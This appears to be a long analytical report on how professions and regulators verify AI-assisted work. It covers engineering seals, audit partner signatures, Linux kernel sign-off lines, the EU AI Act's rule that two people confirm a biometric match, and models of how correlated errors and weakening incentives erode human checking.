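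It also used the errors as evidence that the review had been too shallow. That is fair in this case, but most cursory reviews leave no such evidence. If the AI had produced a correct design, Engineer A would still have broken the same rule, but neither the client nor the ethics board would have had a reason to investigate. The missing safety features are errors of omission, which Engineer A could have found by checking the plans for each feature that local regulations require.

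The ethics board had treated earlier software similarly. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design, as long as the work was under their direction and control. In 1998 it condemned an engineer for offering design services in an unfamiliar field after buying a CD-ROM that promised to let people with no experience design highways. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A had the relevant expertise but had lost a second reader, and the board noted that Engineer A was working in a compromised way without the mentor.

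### Guidance from the licensing bodies

NCEES, the national council of US engineering and surveying boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces it, with a letter explaining that Idaho has not made it law. Under the statement, engineers are to check AI output independently before using it, document methods, data sources and assumptions, and never use AI to work outside their competence. NCEES leaves detailed rules to the states. The statement does not explain how these checks fit NCEES's model rule on responsible charge, which has the same four conditions as Alabama's, including that the engineer contribute to the work before it is completed.

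The Texas engineering board decided that it needed no new rule for AI. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) classes AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers should review AI outputs for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, and they remain responsible for whatever they seal.

North Carolina's licensing board went furthest. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) say engineers must control the work directly, oversee all data input to the AI, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They must also keep records of inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation procedures. The records could matter most, because they would let an investigator see what the signer did before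 signing, which a seal cannot show.

NCARB, the architects' equivalent of NCEES, has not settled how to regulate AI. Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reproduces its position, which followed a 2024 workshop where 150 members of licensing boards disagreed on the question. They nearly agreed that any rule must keep the architect in responsible control, the profession's version of responsible charge, and accountable for everything under their seal. NCARB declined to judge individual tools, but it planned to reassess whether the definition of responsible control suits AI and whether architects should declare their use of it.

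Licensing boards have not yet settled how they would apply any of this to a complaint. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under appropriate professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett also advises firms to start by using AI for scheduling, summaries and correspondence, and to build up their procedures there before using it on anything an engineer will seal. That is sensible, but learning to catch errors in meeting summaries may not teach an engineer much about catching them in a foundation design.

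### Reproducing a large design without AI

The effect of North Carolina's reproducibility requirement, which appears to be the strictest of these standards, depends on how literally a board reads it. Taken literally, it would rule out almost every large generated design, because no engineer could be expected to recreate thousands of an AI's choices exactly. Even two competent engineers given the same building would produce different drawings. A board could also read the requirement to mean that the engineer must be competent to design such a building unaided, given enough time. That reading is workable, but it largely repeats the existing duty of competence, and an engineer could meet it without looking at the AI's design.

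The most useful reading of the guidelines is that the engineer can recalculate the important results by other means. The guidelines require independence only from AI, so ordinary structural analysis software would qualify. Engineers have relied on such software for decades for structures that are impractical to analyse by hand.

The amount of recalculation still matters. In an invented example, an AI tool designs a steel frame with 2,000 beams, columns and connections. At ten minutes each, checking them all by hand would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. An engineer might instead check 60 at random, which takes ten hours. If 40 of the 2,000 are wrong, the sample has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. If only five are wrong, that chance rises to about 86%, and one bad connection may be enough to cause a collapse. Analysis software does far better here than sampling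 because it can check every member against its load in minutes. But if the engineer gives it the AI's own description of the loads, it won't catch an error in them.

Recalculation also doesn't reveal features missing from a design, such as those the client found missing from Engineer A's plans. To find them, an engineer has to work out from the building code and the site what the plans should contain. A workable version of North Carolina's standard would therefore have the engineer set the loads and requirements independently, recalculate the whole design with non-AI tools, and check the plans against each code requirement. This is close to the independent checks in the NCEES statement. It would also allow unusual designs that an engineer could verify but would never have thought of, which a literal reproducibility test might forbid.

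None of these bodies has measured how many errors engineers miss under each standard. Responsible charge plausibly improves checking, because early involvement gives the signer expectations to compare the result with, as it does for a teaching physician who has seen the patient. But this argument rests on reasoning and professional experience. Auditing has better data, because governments changed its signing rules at known dates.

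### The audit partner and the second partner

An audit report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated. For financial years that began on or after 6 April 2008, the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the partner who leads the audit, the *engagement partner*, to sign the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Under the Act, signing does not expose the partner to any additional civil liability, so the change is close to a test of naming the partner without adding liability.

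American audit firms still sign reports in the firm's name. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, raised the idea of a partner signature in 2009. Many firms objected, partly because they feared more lawsuits against individual partners, and the PCAOB instead required them to name the engagement partner on a public form, Form AP. The requirement applies to audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, and the form is usually due within 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

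US rules also require an *engagement quality review* by a second partner or someone of equivalent standing, and the firm may not release its report until this reviewer approves. The reviewer must not have led the same audit in the previous two years and may not make decisions for the audit team. They discuss the team's significant judgments with the engagement partner and read the working papers behind them. British firms must arrange similar reviews for audits of listed companies.

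This is a visible second review, since the reviewer starts from the partner's conclusions and the team's own file. It suits questions of judgment, such as whether a company has set aside enough for bad debts, because an experienced outsider may disagree with the reasoning. It is weaker when the file is incomplete. If an AI tool summarises 400 leases and leaves out a costly clause in one of them, a reviewer who reads the summary will find nothing wrong. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised reviewers who approved audits with serious deficiencies. But inspectors tend to pick risky audits and rarely see the problems that reviewers caught before release, so their findings are weak evidence of how often reviewers usually miss problems.

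Guidance on AI has mostly left these roles as they were. PCAOB staff reported in July 2024 that firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that the firms held staff as responsible for the results as for work done without it. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on documenting AI tools, with a worked example of a tool that picks out unusual accounting entries for auditors to examine. The council also reviewed how the six largest firms approve such tools, and found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

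Large firms therefore split a task that engineering boards leave to one person. A central team approves the tool, and the engagement partner signs for an audit that used it. This is reasonable, since few partners could test a model themselves. But a partner may check less because the tool was approved, while the central team may assume that each audit team will catch the tool's errors.

### Naming the auditor in Britain and the United States

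Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, treated the British rule as a natural experiment. They compared UK companies' accounts from just before and just after the rule took effect, and also compared UK companies with companies abroad.

Researchers cannot observe the errors an auditor missed, so Carcello and Li used indirect signs. One was *abnormal accruals*, the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that a statistical model cannot explain. A large figure may mean managers adjusted profits and the auditor allowed it. After the rule, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies reached an earnings threshold that managers have reason to aim for. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. Audit fees also rose, which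 may reflect extra work or a charge for extra personal risk.

Li also studied the American rule with Lauren Cunningham, Sarah Stein and Nicole Wright in *What's in a Name?* (2019). They used *difference-in-differences* analyses, which take the change in the affected audits and subtract the change over the same period in a comparison group that the rule should not have affected. Using several comparison groups and measures of quality, they found no consistent evidence that naming the partner had improved audits in the first period after the rule.

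Part of the gap may arise because a British partner signs the report itself before publication, while an American partner's name can appear on a separate form weeks later. But a signature alone evidently does not guarantee the British result, since Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that audit quality improved in the Netherlands after it introduced a partner signature in 2006.

Timing is a more serious problem for the British study. The first reports under the rule covered years ending in 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, when auditors had strong reasons to be cautious and companies had less room to inflate their profits. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes the effect of the crisis only if it affected both groups in the same way. The American rule took effect in a calmer period, and the researchers who studied it had more similar groups to compare.

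Naming partners may also have added less in the United States. By 2017 American partners had worked for more than a decade under PCAOB inspections and mandatory rotation, in a country where investors often sue auditors. Their firms and the regulator already knew who had led each audit, so the form gave new information only to the public. British partners faced inspections too, but fewer lawsuits, so their signatures may have added more.

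The safest reading is that naming the signer has little or no effect when the people with power over the signer already know who signed, and that the larger British effect is uncertain. The first finding probably applies to AI-assisted work too. A hospital knows which doctor signed an AI-drafted note and a court knows which lawyer filed a brief, so a further signature from the same person would add little accountability. The rest of the audit evidence applies less well, because an audit lasts for weeks, involves a team, and concerns accounts whose authors may want to mislead, while a doctor may sign a note in five seconds. The audit studies also could not separate the effect of being named from the effect of having to justify a decision, but laboratory experiments on accountability can.

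### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

Software has no licensing board, and most programmers never sign anything with legal force. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a partial exception. Since 2004, every contributor has had to add a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address. By adding it, contributors certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text, that they have the right to submit the code under its open-source licence and accept that the contribution will be public.

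The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line, which takes a few seconds to add, records which tool and model helped. This answers the question of whether to disclose AI use, on which the NSPE ethics board's reasoning and conclusion differed.

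The sign-off is a claim about where the code came from, not about whether it works. A separate line, "Reviewed-by", records that a named person did a technical review and believes the change is sound, without guaranteeing it. An engineer's seal combines control, review and professional opinion in one mark, while the kernel's separate lines let different people vouch for different things. A maintainer can see that an AI-assisted change has a sign-off but no independent review, and can hold it back until somebody reads it.

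## The EU requirement that two people confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires two people to confirm a computer's finding that a face, voice or other biometric trace belongs to a particular person. The rule has not yet taken effect. Its scope is much narrower than that of an engineer's seal or an auditor's signature, which covers a whole design or audit.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. The article forbids the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, from taking any "action or decision" based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person matched, according to Recital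 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding text.

### What the wording covers

The rule applies only to remote biometric identification. The European Commission's examples include police comparing CCTV images of a burglary with a database and a broadcaster searching its archive for public figures. Requiring two trained people for every archive clip seems excessive, since the worst outcome is usually a wrong label. The Commission's exclusions are also a little odd. It does not count a stadium gate camera that picks out banned fans as "remote", because fans step in front of it to get in. Article 14(5) therefore requires a second checker for a fan picked out later from footage of the stands, but not for one wrongly turned away at the gate.

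According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rule by adding human reviewers and calling the system low-risk.

The article applies this requirement to the system's oversight measures, which the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, must either build in or specify for the deployer to carry out. The provider could write the two-person check into the instructions, which the deployer must then follow. It could also program the software to withhold a name until two people have logged a confirmation, which would make the check much harder to skip when staff are busy.

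"Action or decision" is a broad phrase that plainly covers an arrest and probably also a request for the suspect's phone records, so police could not treat an unconfirmed match as a lead. But the ban covers only steps taken "on the basis of" the identification. If officers show a witness the matched person's photograph, they may later say that the arrest rested on the witness. Showing the photograph was arguably an action that needed two confirmations, but a court would have to rule on that. Some wrongful arrests in the United States happened after police showed a witness the photograph of a matched person.

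The article protects people only from being wrongly identified. It does not require a second check when a search finds nobody, whereas the Dutch police have another expert repeat the search.

The phrase "at least two natural persons" rules out using an algorithm as the second checker. But Article 14(5) sets no limit on how many people a deployer may ask, and it has no rule for disagreements. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Two checkers will both confirm a false match 1% of the time. If the deployer asks a third person whenever the first two disagree, the figure rises to 2.8%. If it asks up to five people until two say yes, the figure is about 8%, close to the 10% for a single checker. The Dutch police avoid this by letting the more cautious of two close conclusions stand.

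The Act doesn't define competence or training either, so nobody has to pass a test in comparing faces. "Authority" presumably means that the checker can refuse to confirm without asking a superior. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened Article 4, a general duty on AI literacy that might have helped to fill the gap. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

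### Does "separately" mean "without seeing the first answer"?

The word "separately" probably does not require the two people to check a match independently of each other, although there is a reasonable argument that it should. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required two people to verify and confirm a match, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added "separately" in 2022. A word added during negotiation ought to change something, and the obvious reason to separate two checkers is to stop one from influencing the other. The exception for police also refers to "a separate verification", which suggests two acts of checking rather than one check with two signatures.

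Recital 73 supports a weaker reading. It says that the two people may come from one or more organisations, that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. It adds that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. The recital is compatible with blind verification, but a log with two names and two times satisfies it even if the second person saw the first person's conclusion.

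The most defensible reading is that each person must compare the biometric data and record their own conclusion. Under that reading, a supervisor who countersigns a colleague's report without looking at the images breaks the rule. The second person may see the first person's conclusion, provided they actually make the comparison themselves.

No official source yet settles what "separately" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Harmonised standards, the technical standards that give a provider a legal presumption of compliance, are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published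 their first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow, and in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to make it more open.

The first binding interpretation may therefore come from an assessor. A provider of a biometric identification system may assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise an outside body must examine the system. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, that body is a public supervisor. A supervisor that insisted on blind verification could make it the norm in its country without any change to the law, while a neighbouring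 country's supervisor could accept a click from each of the two people.

### When the duty starts

Article 14 was due to apply to this class of system from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 without changing the article's wording. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Union adopted the regulation in July 2026, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation entered into force six days before the old deadline.

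Many systems will have longer to comply. The duty applies to a design already on the market only if the provider significantly changes it. The grace period covers a type and model rather than each copy sold, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before December 2027 can go on selling the unchanged product afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline.

| System | When the two-person duty applies |
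|---|---|
| Design first sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older design, private user | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Older design intended for public authorities | After a significant change, and by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Parts of the EU's own large border, asylum and police databases, in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

A police force with an ageing face search system could therefore wait until the summer of 2030 to comply. Replacing the matching algorithm would plausibly count as a significant change and bring that date forward, so the force has some reason to delay an upgrade that might reduce false matches.

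### The exception for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used in policing, immigration, asylum or border checks if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police chief can't make that judgment alone, because it has to come from law. But the Act doesn't define what counts as disproportionate or say how specific the law must be. A parliament might exempt urgent searches for missing children, which would be easy to defend, or it might exempt every police search in one sentence.

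If every member state used the exception to the full, Article 14(5) would mainly protect people identified in television archives and at a few stadiums. Of the seven examples of remote biometric identification that the European Commission lists, three are clearly police work: the burglary, a search for offenders in images of child sexual abuse, and a search for a terrorist living undercover. Only the media archive is clearly civilian. Data protection law also stops most private organisations from identifying people by their faces without consent, so shops and landlords make up a small part of lawful use.

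No member state appears to have used the exception as of early December 2026, but there is little reason yet to seek an exemption from a duty that is at least a year away. Later use may be hard to find. The Act requires member states to notify the Commission of their national rules on live facial recognition by police, but not of their use of this exception, so someone would have to search the police and immigration laws of 27 countries.

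A police force that used the exception would still need some human oversight. The other paragraphs of Article 14 would continue to apply, and the Act separately bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of remote biometric identification. One officer who looks at the match and agrees with it could be enough to comply with that rule.

### Permission to search and confirmation of the result

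The two-person rule is separate from the need for a judge's permission, though reports on the Act often mix them up. According to the text of the Act republished by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent imminent threats to life or of terrorism, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Under the paragraph the firm reproduces as *Recital 35*, each use needs express authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance, with an exception for urgent cases.

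The rule for searching recorded images is looser. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but they don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers the ordinary case in which police have a picture of a burglar and are trying to identify the person.

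A judge decides whether police may search at all, normally without having seen any match. The two people who confirm a match check whether it is right, and their confirmation can't make an unauthorised search lawful. The restrictions on live use have applied since February 2025, while the authorisation rule for recorded images and the two-person rule both start in December 2027. If a member state exempts its police from two-person verification, they still need a judge's authorisation.

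When police use a recording to identify a suspect for the first time, the second checker may be the only safeguard the Act adds before they act on the name. This is also the kind of search in which a false match is most likely to lead police to someone they had no other reason to suspect.

### How police already use second examiners

Some existing procedures separate the two examiners more strictly than others. The Dutch police hide each examiner's findings and identity from the other, which would comply with any reading of "separately". In the British procedure, which is not subject to EU law, an operator passes a match to an investigating officer. This would meet the weaker reading only if the officer had been trained to compare faces and compared these ones, rather than just looking into the suspect's movements. In Interpol's face recognition system, trained officers manually examine the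 software's candidates and report each one as "potential candidate", "not a candidate" or "inconclusive". Interpol does not mention a blind second examiner in its public description of the process.

In all of these procedures, a second person only partly solves the problem of lookalikes. A search of hundreds of thousands of photographs returns the faces most like the suspect's, so when the real offender isn't in the database, the checkers get the best lookalike in it. Two people can easily make the same mistake about a lookalike, and the 1% in the example above assumes that their mistakes are independent. Experiments on face matching can show how much better pairs do than one person.

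### Naming automation bias without measuring it

Article 14(4)(b) of the Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to mention a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it. A provider may decide that a warning in the manual is enough. The explicit duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls much of what drives the bias, such as workload and time pressure.

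Enforcement would be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Showing it usually takes many decisions and knowledge of the right answers, which people disagree about in fields like hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Testing a particular oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that EU legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

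Langer and colleagues describe the same choice from an auditor's side. A checklist is cheap, with items such as whether staff know they tend to trust the system too much, but an organisation can tick every box without its overseers catching any errors. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time and the auditor would count the errors they detect. This takes expertise and money, and may have to be repeated when the software or the staff change. The two-person rule suits the checklist, since an auditor can count two names in a log within seconds.

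The objection about right answers is much weaker for biometric matches than for hiring, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and researchers can build test pairs from people whose identity they know. A police force could plant lookalike pairs among real cases as seeded errors. The main difficulty would be planting enough of them. If a force planted 300 false pairs and its checkers wrongly confirmed none, it could be fairly confident that their rate of false confirmations was below 1%. But the Dutch police reported only 424 recognitions in all of 2023, so a force with so few would need to spread the test over years or pool its results with others.

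The rule has a good deal in its favour, even though its effect is unmeasured. It adds little work where matches are rare. Two extra examiners for each of those 424 recognitions would make 848 comparisons a year, plus those for the possible matches they rejected. A wrong match can put an innocent person in a cell. The rule is also specific enough to enforce, unlike a duty to remain aware. The Act requires these systems to log who verified each result, so a defence lawyer who could obtain the log could ask how long after the first person the second confirmed the match, and the police would find it hard to explain a gap of four seconds.

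## What theory predicts about signatures and second checkers

If two examiners each wrongly confirm one false match in ten, both will confirm the same 1% of false matches only if their mistakes are independent. In practice they rarely are, and a second checker may also work less carefully because there is a first. The worked examples use illustrative numbers, not estimates, to show how much of the benefit of a second checker these two problems can remove, and when a single signer has any reason to check.

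### Two checkers who miss the same errors

Let m be the miss rate of each checker and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, one person's miss reveals nothing about whether the other will miss the same error. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors and the second checker adds nothing. The chance that both miss an error is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first part is the share of errors that independent checkers would both miss. The second is the extra share that gets through because the checkers tend to miss the same errors. For the two examiners, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the share of false matches they both confirm from 1% to 5.5%.

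| Who checks | Miss rate of each person | Correlation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | – | 30% |
| Two people | 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Two people | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Two people who each relax | 45% | 0 | 20.3% |
| Two people who each relax | 45% | 0.5 | 32.6% |

In the last row, the pair does worse than one person working alone, which neither problem would cause by itself. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than a single checker once each person's miss rate passes about 42%. For independent checkers, that threshold is nearly 55%.

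Keeping checkers apart does not eliminate the correlation between their errors. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in theory why separately written versions would still fail together more often than if their failures were independent. When programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program and ran each through a million tests, several versions failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict.

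The likely reason is that some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose a quarter of the errors in a set of documents are hard to spot, and each checker misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 30%. But even if two checkers never speak to each other, 21% of the errors will get past both of them, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Blind verification can stop one checker from swaying the other, but hard errors are still hard to see.

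A second check is more useful when it uses a different method from the first. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, software versions that teams develop by different methods are less likely to fail together. Two doctors who only read an AI-drafted note will both miss a symptom that it leaves out, but a nurse who compares the note with the recording might catch it. This also counts in favour of the British police procedure, because an investigating officer who finds out where the suspect was that day may catch a lookalike that a second face examiner would also accept.

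A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme by the standards of human error specialists. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes THERP, a long-established technique that sorts the dependence between one human error and the next into five levels, from zero to complete. Its equation for "high" dependence puts the second person's chance of erring, once the first has erred, halfway between their usual rate and certainty, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. "Moderate" dependence corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, which would let through 12% of errors in the example instead of 19.5%.

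### Why a second checker might make things worse

Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about guards. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more security staff at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that adding staff could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated three mechanisms from Sagan's work in a simple security system, and the results supported two of them.

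Each mechanism has a counterpart in AI-assisted checking. The correlation r represents "common-mode error", in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. "Social shirking" is the rise in each person's miss rate when others share the job. "Overcompensation" means taking more risks because the system seems safe. For example, a police force might run searches on blurrier images because two people will look at the results. The formula leaves out overcompensation because it covers only how many errors checkers miss, not how many reach them.

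In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same is true of the table, where a second checker helps in every row except the last.

A second checker can stop more false matches, but a rule that requires two confirmations also rejects more true ones, because either person can block a match. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, independently, the pair loses 19% of them. Suppose a force reviews 1,000 possible matches, of which 800 are true and 200 are false. One checker who wrongly accepts 30% of false matches lets through 60 of them and loses 80 true ones. An independent pair lets through 18 and loses 152, so it stops 42 more false matches but loses 72 more true ones. If the correlation between the checkers' errors,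 r, is 0.5 for both kinds of mistake, both differences halve, to 21 and 36, but the force still pays for all of the second person's time.

That trade is probably worth making before an arrest but not when tagging a television archive. It also depends on how many of the possible matches are true. If only 200 of the 1,000 were true, an independent second checker would stop 168 more false matches and lose 18 true ones.

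### When a signer has a reason to check

For a single signer, checking costs time, and skipping it does harm to the signer only if several things all happen. The draft has to contain an error that a check would have found, someone has to expose it later, and the signer has to suffer for it. A signer who thinks only of their own money will therefore check if

c < p·d·q·L

Here c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the draft contains an error, d is the chance that a check finds it, q is the chance that someone exposes an error the signer let through, and L is what the signer loses if that happens.

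Suppose there is a 5% chance of an error, a 90% chance that a check finds it, and a 20% chance that a missed error is exposed. If exposure costs the signer $5,000, the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $45 to them. They will skip a careful check that takes $200 of their time. For the check to be worthwhile, the loss would have to exceed about $22,000, or nearly every missed error would have to be exposed, since the check is worth $225 when exposure is certain.

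The answer can differ for two checks of the same brief. Looking up whether ten cited cases exist takes perhaps ten minutes, or $50 at $300 an hour. Opponents look up citations too, so the chance of exposure might be 80%, and the check is then worth $180. A self-interested lawyer who understood the risk would do it, so a lawyer who files invented cases probably didn't understand the risk or was in too much of a hurry to think about it. Reading the ten cases to see whether they support the argument might take five hours and cost $1,500, and a judge is less likely to notice a case that the brief merely stretches. (A lawyer who bills by the hour may get paid for this reading, while one on a fixed fee does not.)

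Most professionals also care about not hurting people, even if no one would find out. A doctor who would give up $5,000 to avoid harming a patient has a reason to check worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $225, even with no chance of exposure. The model therefore understates conscientious people's reason to check, but that reason also shrinks as errors become rarer.

### Better software, weaker checking

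A more accurate AI lowers p, and every incentive to check is proportional to p. If the loss is $25,000 and the other figures are as before, a check is worth $225 when 5% of drafts contain an error, so the signer checks and only 0.5% of the signed documents are wrong. If the software improves so that 4% of drafts contain an error, a check is worth only $180, the signer stops checking, and 4% of the signed documents are wrong. The software's error rate would have to fall to 0.5% before readers were as well off as they were with the older version. Real signers don't stop checking at a sharp threshold, but they may start to skim as errors become rarer.

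Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this for workers who correct AI output and whose effort the employer can't see. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to keep a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, so halving the software's error rate at least doubles it. Under other formulas based on accuracy, the required pay may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as errors vanish. Random spot checks don't solve the problem either, because most of the drafts an auditor picks would have been right whether or not anybody read them.

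The result builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school. They found that a rational manager may rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already shown that an employer who needs human effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

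Rarer errors may also be harder to spot. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so d can fall along with p. It adds that even a motivated reviewer can check only a limited amount in a day.

Some of this loss of vigilance is reasonable. Suppose a missed error does $100,000 of harm to a patient. A $200 check is then worth making for society if at least one draft in 450 contains an error. The signer with $25,000 at stake stops checking once fewer than about one draft in 22 contains an error. Between those two rates, the check is worth making for society but not for the signer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that firms deploying AI verify too little whenever they bear only part of the liability. If fewer than one draft in 450 contains an error, though, a rule that requires the full check costs more than the harm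 it prevents.

The same logic helps explain why two checkers might relax. If the first signer catches nine errors in ten, only 0.5% of the drafts that reach the second contain an error, so in the $45 example a second check is worth $4.50. The first signer also has less reason to check, knowing that a colleague might catch whatever they miss. However, if both record their conclusions before seeing each other's, every disagreement exposes a possible mistake, which raises q for both. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, and experiments comparing pairs with single checkers have tried to measure the net effect.

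### What another certificate can change

In the model, a certificate changes what a signer does only if it raises L or q, or alerts the signer to an overlooked risk. It doesn't make the software err less often, make errors easier to find or shorten the check.

A certification requirement raises L if a false certificate brings a penalty on top of the one for the bad filing. The court rules that took effect in 2026 mostly list sanctions that judges could already impose, so this effect is probably small. The requirement raises q if the signer has to say something that others can disprove. Judge Cronan's form does this by asking how the filer verified each authority. Signing a standard sentence raises neither L nor q.

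Attention matters because signers act on how often they believe the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what an AI can do and set their effort accordingly. Someone who thinks chatbots never invent court cases sees no reason to look one up. A sentence on a court form may be enough to correct that belief, but it can do so only once, so a lawyer signing it for the two-hundredth time learns nothing from it.

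Planted errors are a more dependable remedy, at least in the models. In Yin and colleagues' model, the employer deliberately makes the AI wrong in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to workers who catch the errors. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how good the AI is. In the signer model, a hospital that planted an error in 5% of drafts and noticed every miss would have to attach about $4,400 to each miss to justify a check that costs $200, however much the software improved. The errors have to look natural, or people will learn to recognise them. A hospital would also have to be sure of removing every one before it reached a patient's record.

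An employer can also reward the checking itself. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) predicts that rewarding observable checks leads a wider range of workers to verify AI output instead of just passing it on, though the effect varies with their ability. Medicare's rule for teaching physicians is somewhat similar, since it pays for presence at the key part of a visit. The risk is that people will produce evidence of checking, such as a file left open on a screen, without actually checking.

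### The moral crumple zone

If d is close to zero, even a large penalty may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose a careful reading has only a 5% chance of finding that the doctor's AI-drafted note leaves out a symptom, and the loss if someone exposes the omission is $100,000. With p at 5% and q at 20%, reading carefully saves the doctor $50 on average, less than the $200 it costs. But every note they sign carries an expected loss of about $1,000. The rule moves a large risk onto the doctor and gives them hardly any reason to read more closely, so their sensible response is to refuse to use the tool.

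In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names a position like this one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the automated system instead, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it.

At Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so operators relied on a misleading reading, decided there was too much water and shut off the pumps adding more. Managers had known for weeks that the part that set off the accident was faulty. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

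Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who stalled the plane. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the failure is treated as the pilot's. A software company that tells customers a clinician must review every note gets similar protection, because any error in a signed note is then also the clinician's failure to review it.

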